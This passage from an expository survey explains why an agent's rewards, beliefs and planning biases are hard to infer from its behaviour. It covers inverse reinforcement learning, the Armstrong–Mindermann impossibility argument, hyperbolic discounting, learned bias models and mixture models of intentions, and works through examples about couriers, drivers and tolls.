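T contains the true transition probabilities, and T̃ contains the ones the person plans with. If the person mistakes a passage for a wall, the formula's last factor is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 180 times the largest reward, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20 times that reward. The formula allows a large error but doesn't show that one occurs, so the mazes are better evidence.

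The joint method worked because the researchers knew which feature a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that real settings have far more candidates. Inference is even harder when the agent has a concept that the observer lacks. A driver may think of B as the way past her old school, but an observer who measures only minutes and tolls can't include that in the reward or in a list of possible construals.

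### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent in a new situation without knowing its model of cause and effect. They let the observer see the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would have to infer it. They assume that the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

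Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The system then moves to a population that takes another drug, which gives everyone high blood pressure. For the original 40%, treatment 1 has a known advantage of 0.2, averaged over all patients. The other 60% have never had high blood pressure, so the system's model could favour either treatment for them by up to 0.6 on the same average. Overall, the system could rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

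In general, suppose an intervention fixes some variables at z and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

$$E_d[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)-E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z)-\big(1-P_{d^*}(z)\big)>0$$

Y is the utility, and the last bracket is the share of cases under d* in which the observer never saw z. For treatment 0, the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the decision doesn't affect z, the condition can hold only when z already occurred in more than half the cases. Whenever the condition fails, two models fit everything the observer saw but imply different decisions.

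Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, but weaker assumptions widen it. For example, if the model's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. The observer can't rule out any decision if the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not what. The same is true if the agent pursues a different utility from the one the observer sees and the relationship between the two is unknown.

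Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an agent intends to be fair, meaning that its own model predicts the same utility for a person if she had belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with a predicted difference of zero, so behaviour alone can never show that the agent intends to be unfair. It also cannot show that the agent is close to fair.

Someone inferring a motive has the same problem in reverse. If the medical system switches to treatment 0 in the new population, it may still be pursuing the patients' recovery but have different expectations about the 60% whom nobody had seen with high blood pressure. The proof that two environments can determine the courier's reward assumed that she knew where the trams went in both. If she keeps taking the red tram after the swap, she may be acting out of habit, or she may still want to reach the centre and not know that the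 routes have changed.

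## Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

An observer who knows exactly what the courier believes about the trams still has to assume something about how she turns her wants into rides. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can infer without it. They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, and write it as a function p. The courier's skill, biases and carelessness all belong to p, her wants belong to R, and the observer sees only the policy that results:

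$$p(R)=\pi$$

A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her behaviour if it satisfies this equation. Here are three pairs that do:

| Planner | Reward for each hour she starts in the centre | Red trams, routes as usual | Red trams, routes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with some noise | +1.54 | 80% | 20% |
| Anti-rational, with some noise | −1.54 | 80% | 20% |
| Indifferent (follows a fixed rule for each timetable, whatever the reward) | 0 | 80% | 20% |

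The anti-rational courier hates the centre but plans her rides to spend as much time there as possible. Her planner, −p, treats every reward as the rational planner p would treat its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) under any timetable. Swapping the routes could identify the courier's reward only because the observer already knew her planner, and no number of further changes would distinguish these three pairs.

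Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine built to serve the courier. Whatever the machine does, some compatible reward makes it fall short of the best policy for that reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

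An anti-rational courier sounds like a contrived theory, and scientists normally reject contrived theories in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take a program that produces any compatible pair. One short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", makes it produce the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
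2. Take a program that produces the policy. A short addition turns it into the indifferent pair, whose planner always returns that policy and whose reward is zero. Another short addition gives a "greedy" pair, with a reward of one for whatever the policy does and a planner that takes the best immediate reward. Reversing both signs gives an anti-greedy pair.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair.
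4. Reversing both signs also takes only a few bits when the pair is the true one, so a person's real reward and its negative come out about equally simple.

The proof holds for programming languages in which these operations are short. Somebody could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single zero. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

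They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that the true pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on how the question is worded. Choosing a particular pair therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

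A standard simplicity prior gives each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−K). If the conjecture is true and the true pair is, say, 1,000 bits longer than the indifferent one, the odds against it are 2^1000 to one, and no data can improve them because both pairs predict the same behaviour. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is about as complex as its rivals. A gap of five bits would still favour one pair by 32 to 1, but a gap that small could easily come from the choice of programming language.

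Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity also favours the indifferent pair, while limiting only the planner's favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

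### Extra assumptions

The theorem applies to an observer who has only the policy and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people can infer more because they share *normative assumptions*, such as what is reasonable to want, which no amount of behaviour could establish. They also consider looking inside the agent. A poker player with a full house calls her opponent's confident bet. If she wants his money, she is relying on the odds that his cards are weaker. If she is in love with him and wants him to win, she is taking his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. These opposite rewards produce the same call. Someone who could read her decision procedure and knew what each part stood for might see whether it used the cards or his manner.

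This also suggests a limit to the simplicity result. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may well store something like a reward and plan with it. Building the indifferent pair means copying that entire program and labelling all of it "planner", so the program would still contain the person's wants, wrongly labelled as part of the planner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that observers may avoid the problem by assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people make good use of limited time and computing power. This counts against the anti-rational courier, because working out a good plan to make herself miserable is a poor use of effort. It doesn't count against a courier who gets a point for whatever she does, since she hardly needs to plan. To exclude her, the observer must also limit how complicated a reward can be. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this approach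 and expected it to be extremely difficult in practice. It is better seen as one of the normative assumptions they were asking for than as a refutation of their theorem.

### Nine days to write a paper

An observer's conclusion can depend on which planner they assume. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can either wait or work, which takes one unit of effort and finishes the paper. The finished paper is worth R to her, minus a tiny amount for each day's delay. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

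A fully rational Alice would work on the first day if R were clearly above 1, and otherwise never. An observer who assumes rationality with random lapses therefore takes each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care about the paper. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, this observer was very confident after six days that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally worked, the estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. No value of R explains eight days of waiting followed by a day of work, so the observer attributed the whole record to randomness, which provides no information about R.

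*Hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of temptation, explains the record much better. It divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts in this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Suppose that k is 1, that the paper is worth 2.6 to Alice, and that she gets the benefit the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, her options look like this:

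| When she works | Value as it looks to her today |
|---|---|
| Today | −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37 |
| In two days | −1/3 + 2.6/4 = 0.32 |
| In three days | −1/4 + 2.6/5 = 0.27 |
| Never | 0 |

Every morning, she prefers to work tomorrow. On the ninth day, tomorrow is too late, and she prefers working to never finishing. Her behavior is exactly what the observer saw, although the paper was worth 2.6 times the effort from the start.

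Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. This observer was right never to become confident that Alice didn't care, since her waiting was consistent with both indifference and procrastination.

A wrong account of what someone wants can predict her behaviour well. In one example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, but will be wrong if a shortcut to the goal appears. A model can also fit well when its assumptions about how she plans are wrong. The maximum-entropy model can fit almost any policy, but as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, the fitted reward may not be the agent's own if she doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

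### Temptation on the way to lunch

The Alice in the table is a *naive* discounter, who expects to keep to today's plan tomorrow. A *sophisticated* discounter knows that she will keep putting things off. With the same numbers, she would write the paper on day three, because she foresees that she otherwise won't start until day six, and on day three she values that slightly less than writing it immediately (0.27 against 0.30). Two people who value the paper equally and are equally impatient can therefore finish six days apart.

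*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes both types in a Bayesian model that infers rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Its agents walk through a small town to lunch. A naive walker sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If an observer knows that the walker who stopped for donuts is naive, the observer can infer that the café is worth more to her than the donut shop, because she headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts as she passed.

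In one test, the walker ate donuts at two lunches and took the long way to the café at a third. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. The researchers' model, which allows for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 human judges, 27 (54%) agreed, which is too few to show that most people would. The walker was invented, so she has no real preference to check these answers against.

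Their other experiments show that people needed some idea of what a walker wanted before they diagnosed a bias. Some participants saw her go to the café twice before she took one of the two routes, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. People who saw only one route, with no history, more often mentioned a different preference or a false belief.

A known bias can even help an observer infer what an agent wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards nearby, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more, so the observer can tell which one that is. An observer who didn't know about the optimism could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the same move.

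### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out an anti-rational person, who could also plan in the same way every time. So one of their methods also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, and the other that the person is close to optimal.

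Both methods use a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. When some rewards are known, the researchers train the network to turn those rewards into the observed behaviour. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown rewards until its output matches the rest of the behaviour. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

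The study tested the methods in 14 × 14 mazes with six kinds of simulated agent: an optimal agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, and one that underestimated this. Each kind also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages these scores over the agents in each group.

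| How the method models the planner | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be noisily optimal | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from an optimal starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learned with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
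| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The gain was clearest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the method with known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for a network that assumed noisy optimality. But for agents without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimality, even though five of the six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that these agents usually reached the best square anyway, which is enough to earn a high score. Errors in the rest of the inferred reward therefore have fairly little effect on the score.

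The researchers conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with what the network loses by planning only approximately. With an optimal agent, exact planning scored 98%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 87%. Exact planning also scored higher with most of the agents without noise, but it did far worse with most of the noisy ones, and the learned planner came out well ahead overall. The researchers' conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic, although an exact planner that also modelled noise might have beaten both.

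The network without a starting point supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Its inferred rewards were almost useless, at 3%, yet it predicted behaviour better than the others. In new mazes with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62% for the method that knew some of the rewards. The planner and reward together described the agent well, even though the reward alone gave almost no information about what the agent wanted.

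In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without modelling the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, this approaches the best inference the behaviour allows, and they report nearly the highest possible performance on the 2019 test. The method works even for gestures or hopeless attempts, provided that the people in the training examples behave like the people whose rewards the network infers.

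The method still gets its normative assumptions from the labels. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in the training data, the method would learn the reversed rewards just as well. When the data comes from real people, somebody has to decide what each person wanted, such as whether a procrastinator wanted to finish or didn't care.

A planner may also change while the observer watches. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider somebody who starts badly and improves with practice. In one version, her average shortfall compared with good behaviour shrinks towards zero, and in the other, her policy approaches the exponential rule. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and show that none is possible for others. An observer who treated her early mistakes as choices could easily infer that she wanted their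 results.

### Whether a smoker values smoking

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model might predict this behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, a smoker called Bob who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the harm, or think that he would inevitably start again. A reward for smoking predicts what he would do in many hypothetical situations, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that he may still not value smoking, and that a machine assisting him should not keep offering him cigarettes.

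Others would say that Bob does prefer to smoke, and that he is either mistaken about his own preferences or wishes he had different ones. They would say we call his wish to quit his "true" value only because we approve of it. This view treats his actions as evidence of his preferences and allows for self-deception. But if people always prefer what they do, then Alice preferred to write her paper at the last minute and the naive walker never wanted to reach the café. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail.

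If Bob threw away his cigarettes every night or walked the long way home to avoid the tobacconist, he would resemble the sophisticated walker, and a simple liking for smoking would explain his behaviour poorly. It would be clear that he was in conflict, but not which side to count as his values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, over different time horizons and levels of abstraction, and says it is unclear which layer should have authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour what people would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed, but an observer rarely sees people in that condition.

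This version of Bob is trying both to get a cigarette this evening and to stop smoking this year. A reward fitted to his purchases is enough for a shop forecasting its sales, which only needs to know that he wants the cigarette. A doctor who wants to help him also needs to know that he is trying to quit.

### Reasons and rewards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even to someone with no biases or addictions. People act for reasons, which include desires, judgements and intentions, but a reward function represents only how much better one thing is than another. Suppose a driver takes route B because she promised to collect a colleague who lives there. A standard reward function can represent the promise only if the modeller has included it in the state. A reward function that scores whole histories avoids this problem, but then a function that gives one point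 to exactly what she did, and nothing to any other history, would explain her behaviour just as well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always rank their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, and may not find them equally good. A utility function has to assign one option a higher value or assign both the same value. They propose modelling such decisions in three stages. The person evaluates each option by separate standards, tries to weigh the standards against each other, and then decides, even if the weighing left some options unranked.

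A defender of reward functions can reply that a model can include reasons as features. If quiet roads and kept promises are features alongside travel time and tolls, the weights summarise how a driver trades them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply but don't think it is enough. Whether an action is helpful, for example, depends on what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier, which an observer can't tell from a map. The weights also don't explain why the driver makes those trade-offs.

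Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are still useful, partly because they are compact, and that any replacement should be compact too. A complete list of someone's preferences between possible histories would be enormous and would give little guidance about new choices. Despite their doubts about inferring rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann say that a reward is usually much shorter than the policy it describes. Some forecasts also don't depend on finding the right reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result that certain predictions about changed conditions can be determined even when the data don't determine the reward.

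Suppose roadworks add five minutes to route A. With the fitted weights, A's share falls from 60% to 33%, while B's rises to 50% and C's to 17%. The council can plan with those figures if drivers' choices keep depending on minutes and tolls in the same way, even if no driver has ever thought in those terms. But if the colleague on route B takes a day off, the driver who promised to collect her may switch to A, and the council can't predict that from the weights on minutes and tolls.

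## What data and assumptions richer models need

If the observer had only one trip from the driver who promised to collect a colleague, she would look like any other driver on route B. Suppose each of the ten drivers supplies one trip, six on A, three on B and one on C. This record could come from settled drivers, who never change roads, or from drivers who all choose at random each morning, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Single trips from a million more drivers wouldn't help if settled drivers divide among the roads in those proportions, because each new driver's trip has a 60% chance of being on A either way.

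A second trip from each driver helps distinguish settled drivers from drivers who choose at random each time, if the observer knows who made each trip. Settled drivers would all repeat their first choice, but ten drivers choosing at random would all do so only about once in 2,400 times. Ten labelled trips from each driver would leave no real doubt about which kind they are.

### Panels and cross-sections

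In economics, *panel data* are repeated observations of the same identified people. A *repeated cross-section* samples different people each time, or the same people without recording who they are. A camera that counts cars but doesn't read number plates produces a repeated cross-section.

Suppose the camera records 60% of drivers on A before the council abolishes the toll and 80% afterwards. The simplest explanation is that 20% of all drivers moved to A and none left, but the counts also fit 40% moving to A and 20% leaving. The share of drivers who switched could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Any drivers who left A, like the one who paid the toll for a quiet road, would be especially informative about motives. Identifying them requires a panel that follows the same drivers before and after the change, because the camera records only totals.

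Panel data show that a person repeats a behaviour, but not why. Tran and colleagues warn against confusing different sources of correlation in travel data. Lasting differences between travellers make one person's trips resemble each other, shared roads make routes resemble each other, and congestion makes one traveller's choice depend on another's. A neural network can predict well without separating these sources. Tran and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which source their model represents and which test would distinguish that model from one without the correlation.

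### Why a third trip helps

Two trips per driver can show that drivers differ, but not what the types of driver are. Suppose the observer records only whether a driver paid the toll. In a large panel, drivers pay on 60% of trips, and 45% of drivers pay on both of their first two trips. All four explanations in the table fit those two figures exactly, but they make different predictions for three trips.

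| Explanation | Toll, toll, toll | Toll, toll, free | Toll, free, toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the drivers pay 90% of the time, half pay 30% | 37.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 80% of drivers pay 75% of the time, 20% never pay | 33.8% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| 36% of drivers always pay, 64% pay 37.5% of the time | 39.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| All drivers are alike, but pay 75% of the time after paying and 37.5% after not paying | 33.8% | 11.3% | 5.6% |

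In the first three rows, each driver has a fixed chance of paying, whatever she did on the previous trip. Two types of driver then have three unknowns: a chance of paying for each type, p₁ and p₂, and the share of drivers who belong to the first type. Write m₁ for the share of drivers who pay on one trip, m₂ for the share who pay on two out of two, and m₃ for the share who pay on three out of three. Two trips supply only m₁ and m₂. The third trip supplies m₃, and the types follow from

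$$p_1+p_2=\frac{m_3-m_1m_2}{m_2-m_1^2},\qquad p_1p_2=m_1(p_1+p_2)-m_2$$

If m₃ is 0.378, the sum is 1.2 and the product is 0.27, so the two chances are 0.9 and 0.3. Since the average is 0.6, the two types are equally common. If the drivers don't differ at all, m₂ equals m₁², the denominator is zero and there are no separate types to find. If the types differ only slightly, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies errors in m₃. Even in this example, the observer would need between 500 and 600 drivers for the gap between the first two rows to reach two standard errors.

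Three types have five unknowns, while T trips under fixed conditions supply only T numbers, so the observer needs at least five trips per driver. Varying the conditions can reduce the number of trips needed. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods can be enough if the conditions take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond differently enough to changes in them. This result assumes that conditions change in the same way for every type.

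Suppose the toll has three levels and the panel includes drivers who face every combination of them over three trips. The observer then has 19 numbers: three shares for single trips, six for pairs and ten for triples. A model with three types has only 11 unknowns, which are each type's chance of paying at each toll and the population shares of two types. Having more numbers than unknowns doesn't prove that the solution is unique. The types also have to respond differently to the toll, because varying it would add no information if they all ignored it.

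### When one trip affects the next

The last row of the table has only one type of driver, but each driver tends to repeat her previous choice. It matches the second row on two trips and on three tolls in a row, but the order of the trips distinguishes the two rows. With fixed types and no habit, "toll, toll, free" is as common as "toll, free, toll". With habit, "toll, toll, free" is twice as common because it requires one change of road instead of two.

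Real drivers may differ from each other and also have habits. Kasahara and Shimotsu allow for both with six observations per person. Higgins and Jochmans (2023) explain the argument in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*. The observer selects people who were in the same state at the first, third and fifth observations. Among the selected people of one type, the second, fourth and sixth observations are then independent of each other, as in the case of three separate trips.

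Higgins and Jochmans also point out that the argument identifies the types separately for each state but doesn't match them across states, a gap that other researchers have often overlooked when citing the result. An observer might learn that after paying the toll, one type pays again 90% of the time and the other 50%, and that after a free trip the figures are 60% and 20%. She wouldn't know whether the drivers who pay 90% of the time after a toll are the ones who pay 60% or 20% of the time after a free trip, so she couldn't say how strong either type's habit is.

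Their own proof closes the gap with only four observations, by using sequences that pass from one state to another. If each choice depends on the last p observations instead of only the last one, it needs 3 + p. In outline, it requires three things:

- from any state, no type's chances for the next state can be a weighted combination of the other types' chances;
- for each state, the types must differ in how likely they are to leave and return by particular paths;
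- some state must connect to every other state for every type.

With four observations, the first condition allows at most as many types as there are states. If the states are the three roads a driver can take, four observations allow at most three types, and six allow at most nine.

Even when the types are identifiable, they can be hard to estimate. Higgins and Jochmans simulated 500 people making four choices between two options. One type changed its choice 70 to 80% of the time and the other 20 to 30%. The true share of the first type was 40%, but even with types this different, its estimate had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

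Models in which types change over time need further assumptions. Higgins and Jochmans describe a 2012 result by Hu and Shum that allows a person's type to follow a Markov chain, as intentions do in switching models. Their result also uses four observations, but it requires as many observable states as types and outside knowledge of how to order the types, for instance that one type always chooses higher values on average. A researcher studying a mouse in a maze would struggle to put "thirsty", "exploring" and "tired" in such an order.

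### How different the types have to be

*On Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2016) gives a method that works with records only three states long. It requires at least twice as many states as types, so three roads are too few for even two types. It also requires a technical condition that almost all randomly chosen mixtures satisfy. The method needs accurate estimates of how often each sequence of three states occurs, which take a great deal of data. According to *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024), methods that use such short records have needed 100 million of them to bring the classification error below 10%.

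Gupta and colleagues' motivating example is a maps app whose users never state their intent. Some want to find a nearby business, some want directions and others only want to see where they are. The researchers hope to recover these intents from sequences of taps and swipes. But they note that experienced and new users may behave differently either because they have different goals or because experienced users do the same tasks more efficiently. The method would find two types of behaviour in both cases.

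Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, study longer records from mixtures of decision processes. They prove that their method can label every trajectory correctly with high probability. For K types and S states, leaving out logarithms and constants, it needs about

$$K^2S\ \text{trajectories, each of length}\ K^{3/2}\,t_{\text{mix}}$$

where the mixing time t_mix is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started. The constants depend on how different the types are. For every pair of types, there must be some action in some state that both use regularly and that leads to different results for each. Halving the size of that difference multiplies the required length by 64 and the number of trajectories by 256, though Kausik and colleagues call this part of the bound conservative.

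Tests of the method used an 8 × 8 grid with two types, 1,000 trajectories and a mixing time of about 25 steps. Errors in the initial grouping fell sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long. The complete method averaged 96.6% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximisation from random starting points.

This guarantee concerns differences in how the world responds to actions. In the experiment, both types followed the same policy, but one type's world pushed it towards bad squares. Drivers with different motives on the same roads are the opposite case, because their policies may differ but a left turn leads to the same junction whoever makes it. The observer can work around this by ignoring the turns and treating each driver's sequence of junctions as a Markov chain, so that a difference in policy becomes a difference between chains. The drivers must still choose differently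 at some junction they all visit often enough, and the observer cannot detect a difference in motive that never affects a turn.

Learning what the types are is also easier than assigning each driver to one. Suppose half the drivers pay the toll 90% of the time and half pay it 30% of the time. With enough drivers, three trips from each are enough to identify these figures. But a driver who paid on two of her three trips has only a 56% chance of belonging to the first type, and even the best rule puts about 12% of drivers in the wrong group. With ten trips per driver, the error is about 1%. More drivers would make the estimated types more accurate but would not lower these error rates.

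Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, prove a limit of this kind that applies to any reasonably stable method. For long trajectories, they measure the difference between two types by

$$D=\sum_s \pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s),\,p'(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here π(s) is the share of time the first type spends in state s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' probabilities of moving from s to each possible next state. A junction contributes little to D if drivers seldom reach it or if both types behave alike there. Labeling nearly every trajectory correctly requires the length of each trajectory, multiplied by the smallest D between any two types, to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

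By contrast, methods that group trajectories by how similar they look need the groups to be far enough apart. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) assumes that the largest spread within any group is smaller than the smallest distance between groups. Trajectories grouped by motive may not meet this condition. In an earlier test, the simulated arm reached each of six targets with its elbow bent either way, so its trajectories formed twelve well-separated groups for six goals.

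### Why the number of intentions may be an artefact

All these results assume that there are a few distinct types. Suppose instead that drivers' chances of paying the toll are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An observer who saw three trips from each of an unlimited number of drivers would find m₁ = 1/2, m₂ = 1/3 and m₃ = 1/4. The formulas above would then give two equally common types, who pay 79% and 21% of the time and which fit the data exactly.

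With five trips each, the two types no longer fit the data, but three do, paying 89%, 50% and 11% of the time. With seven trips each, the observer needs four types. The number of types depends only on how many trips she recorded, though each answer would look like a discovery.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a stronger result for many common mixture models. They consider a model that assigns probabilities to different numbers of groups but gets the shape of each group slightly wrong. Suppose no finite number of these groups reproduces the true distribution, but adding more can bring the model as close to it as you like. Then the probability of each particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding groups to correct the error in their shape. If the researcher sets an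 upper limit on the number of groups, the estimate typically ends up at that limit.

One example of this uses gene-expression data. At any one sample size, the model's estimate of the number of groups seemed nearly certain, but the estimate rose as more data were added. Two laboratories studying the same tissue could therefore reach different conclusions only because one had more samples.

The theorem doesn't cover the toll example, where a short record of yes-or-no choices limits how many types the data can support, and Cai and colleagues don't discuss inverse reinforcement learning. But the exponential rule is at best an approximation to how drivers choose, and a mixture can easily compensate for the error by adding intentions. If drivers have habits that the model doesn't allow for, it can fit their repeated choices by adding types. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the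 number of components* (2022) describes misspecification as common in practice, and perhaps universal.

Standard ways of choosing the number of groups, K, are unreliable. Kausik and colleagues suggest comparing likelihoods for different values of K, but cite a 2022 result by Fitzpatrick and Stewart that this can give the wrong number even with infinite data. Choi and Kim used a Dirichlet process to let the data determine the number of intentions, but Cai and colleagues cite proofs by Miller and Harrison that its usual form doesn't settle on the true number even when the model describes each group exactly right.

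A set of trajectories does not always have a true number of groups. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contrasts recordings of several neurons, which come from a definite number of cells, with collections of images or documents, whose groups may exist only for convenience. Drivers who each follow one of two navigation apps form two definite groups, as the neuron recordings do. If drivers instead differ in how much they mind tolls, "the thrifty" and "the hurried" are names for the two ends of a scale.

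A researcher can check for this by refitting the model on a quarter of the drivers, then half, then all of them, and by doing the same with shorter and longer records. If the number of intentions keeps rising as the data grows, it is probably an artefact. A stable number is more encouraging, but the groups could still differ in habits or beliefs instead of motives.

### Ninety-nine days of dull work

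Accurate predictions don't establish the motive either. In the earlier example, a person does 99 days of dull work for a goal on day 100, and an observer who assumes she enjoys the work is right 99% of the time. Suppose a second observer understands that she wants the goal but wrongly expects her to rest on two of the days. The second observer is right only 98% of the time, so if we chose between them by accuracy, we would pick the one who is wrong about what she wants.

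Scoring the probabilities instead of the single best guess doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the first observer gives dull work a 99% chance every day, and the second gives a 94% chance to what she actually does each day, including on day 100. The first observer still scores higher, with a total log-likelihood of −5.6 compared with −6.2, because the small gains on the other 99 days outweigh the large loss on day 100.

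Suppose somebody cancels the goal on day 50 and she stops working. The first observer gave that a 1% chance. If the second gave it 94%, this day favours the second observer by 94 to 1. An ordinary working day favours the first by only 0.99 to 0.94, so it would take about 88 of them to offset day 50. A test of motives should therefore give most weight to situations where the proposed motives predict different things, even if those situations are rare.

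### Tests that separate the explanations

Changing one feature of the environment can create such a situation. Suppose a driver takes route B every day. The table gives the simplest prediction for each of four explanations, assuming she hears about the change.

| Why she avoids A | Toll abolished | Sign says A is open | Free toll tag | B closed for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes paying | Switches to A | Stays on B | Stays on B | Takes C, then returns to B |
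| Thinks A is closed | Stays on B | Switches to A | Stays on B | Takes C, then returns to B |
| Has no tag for the gates | Switches to A | Stays on B | Switches to A | Takes C, then returns to B |
| Habit | Stays on B | Stays on B | Stays on B | Takes A and may keep using it |

Abolishing the toll removes both the price and the need for a tag, so it can't separate the first explanation from the third. Giving her a tag while keeping the toll changes only whether she has a tag. The council would also do better to give tags to a random half of the drivers than to everyone at once. If everyone got one in the week the schools closed, drivers might change roads because of the holiday rather than the tags.

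Real behaviour would be less clear-cut than these predictions. A driver may both dislike the toll and lack a tag, so neither a tag alone nor a small discount would change her route. She could also learn something about A while B is closed, so if she stays on A after B reopens, she may have changed her beliefs as well as broken a habit.

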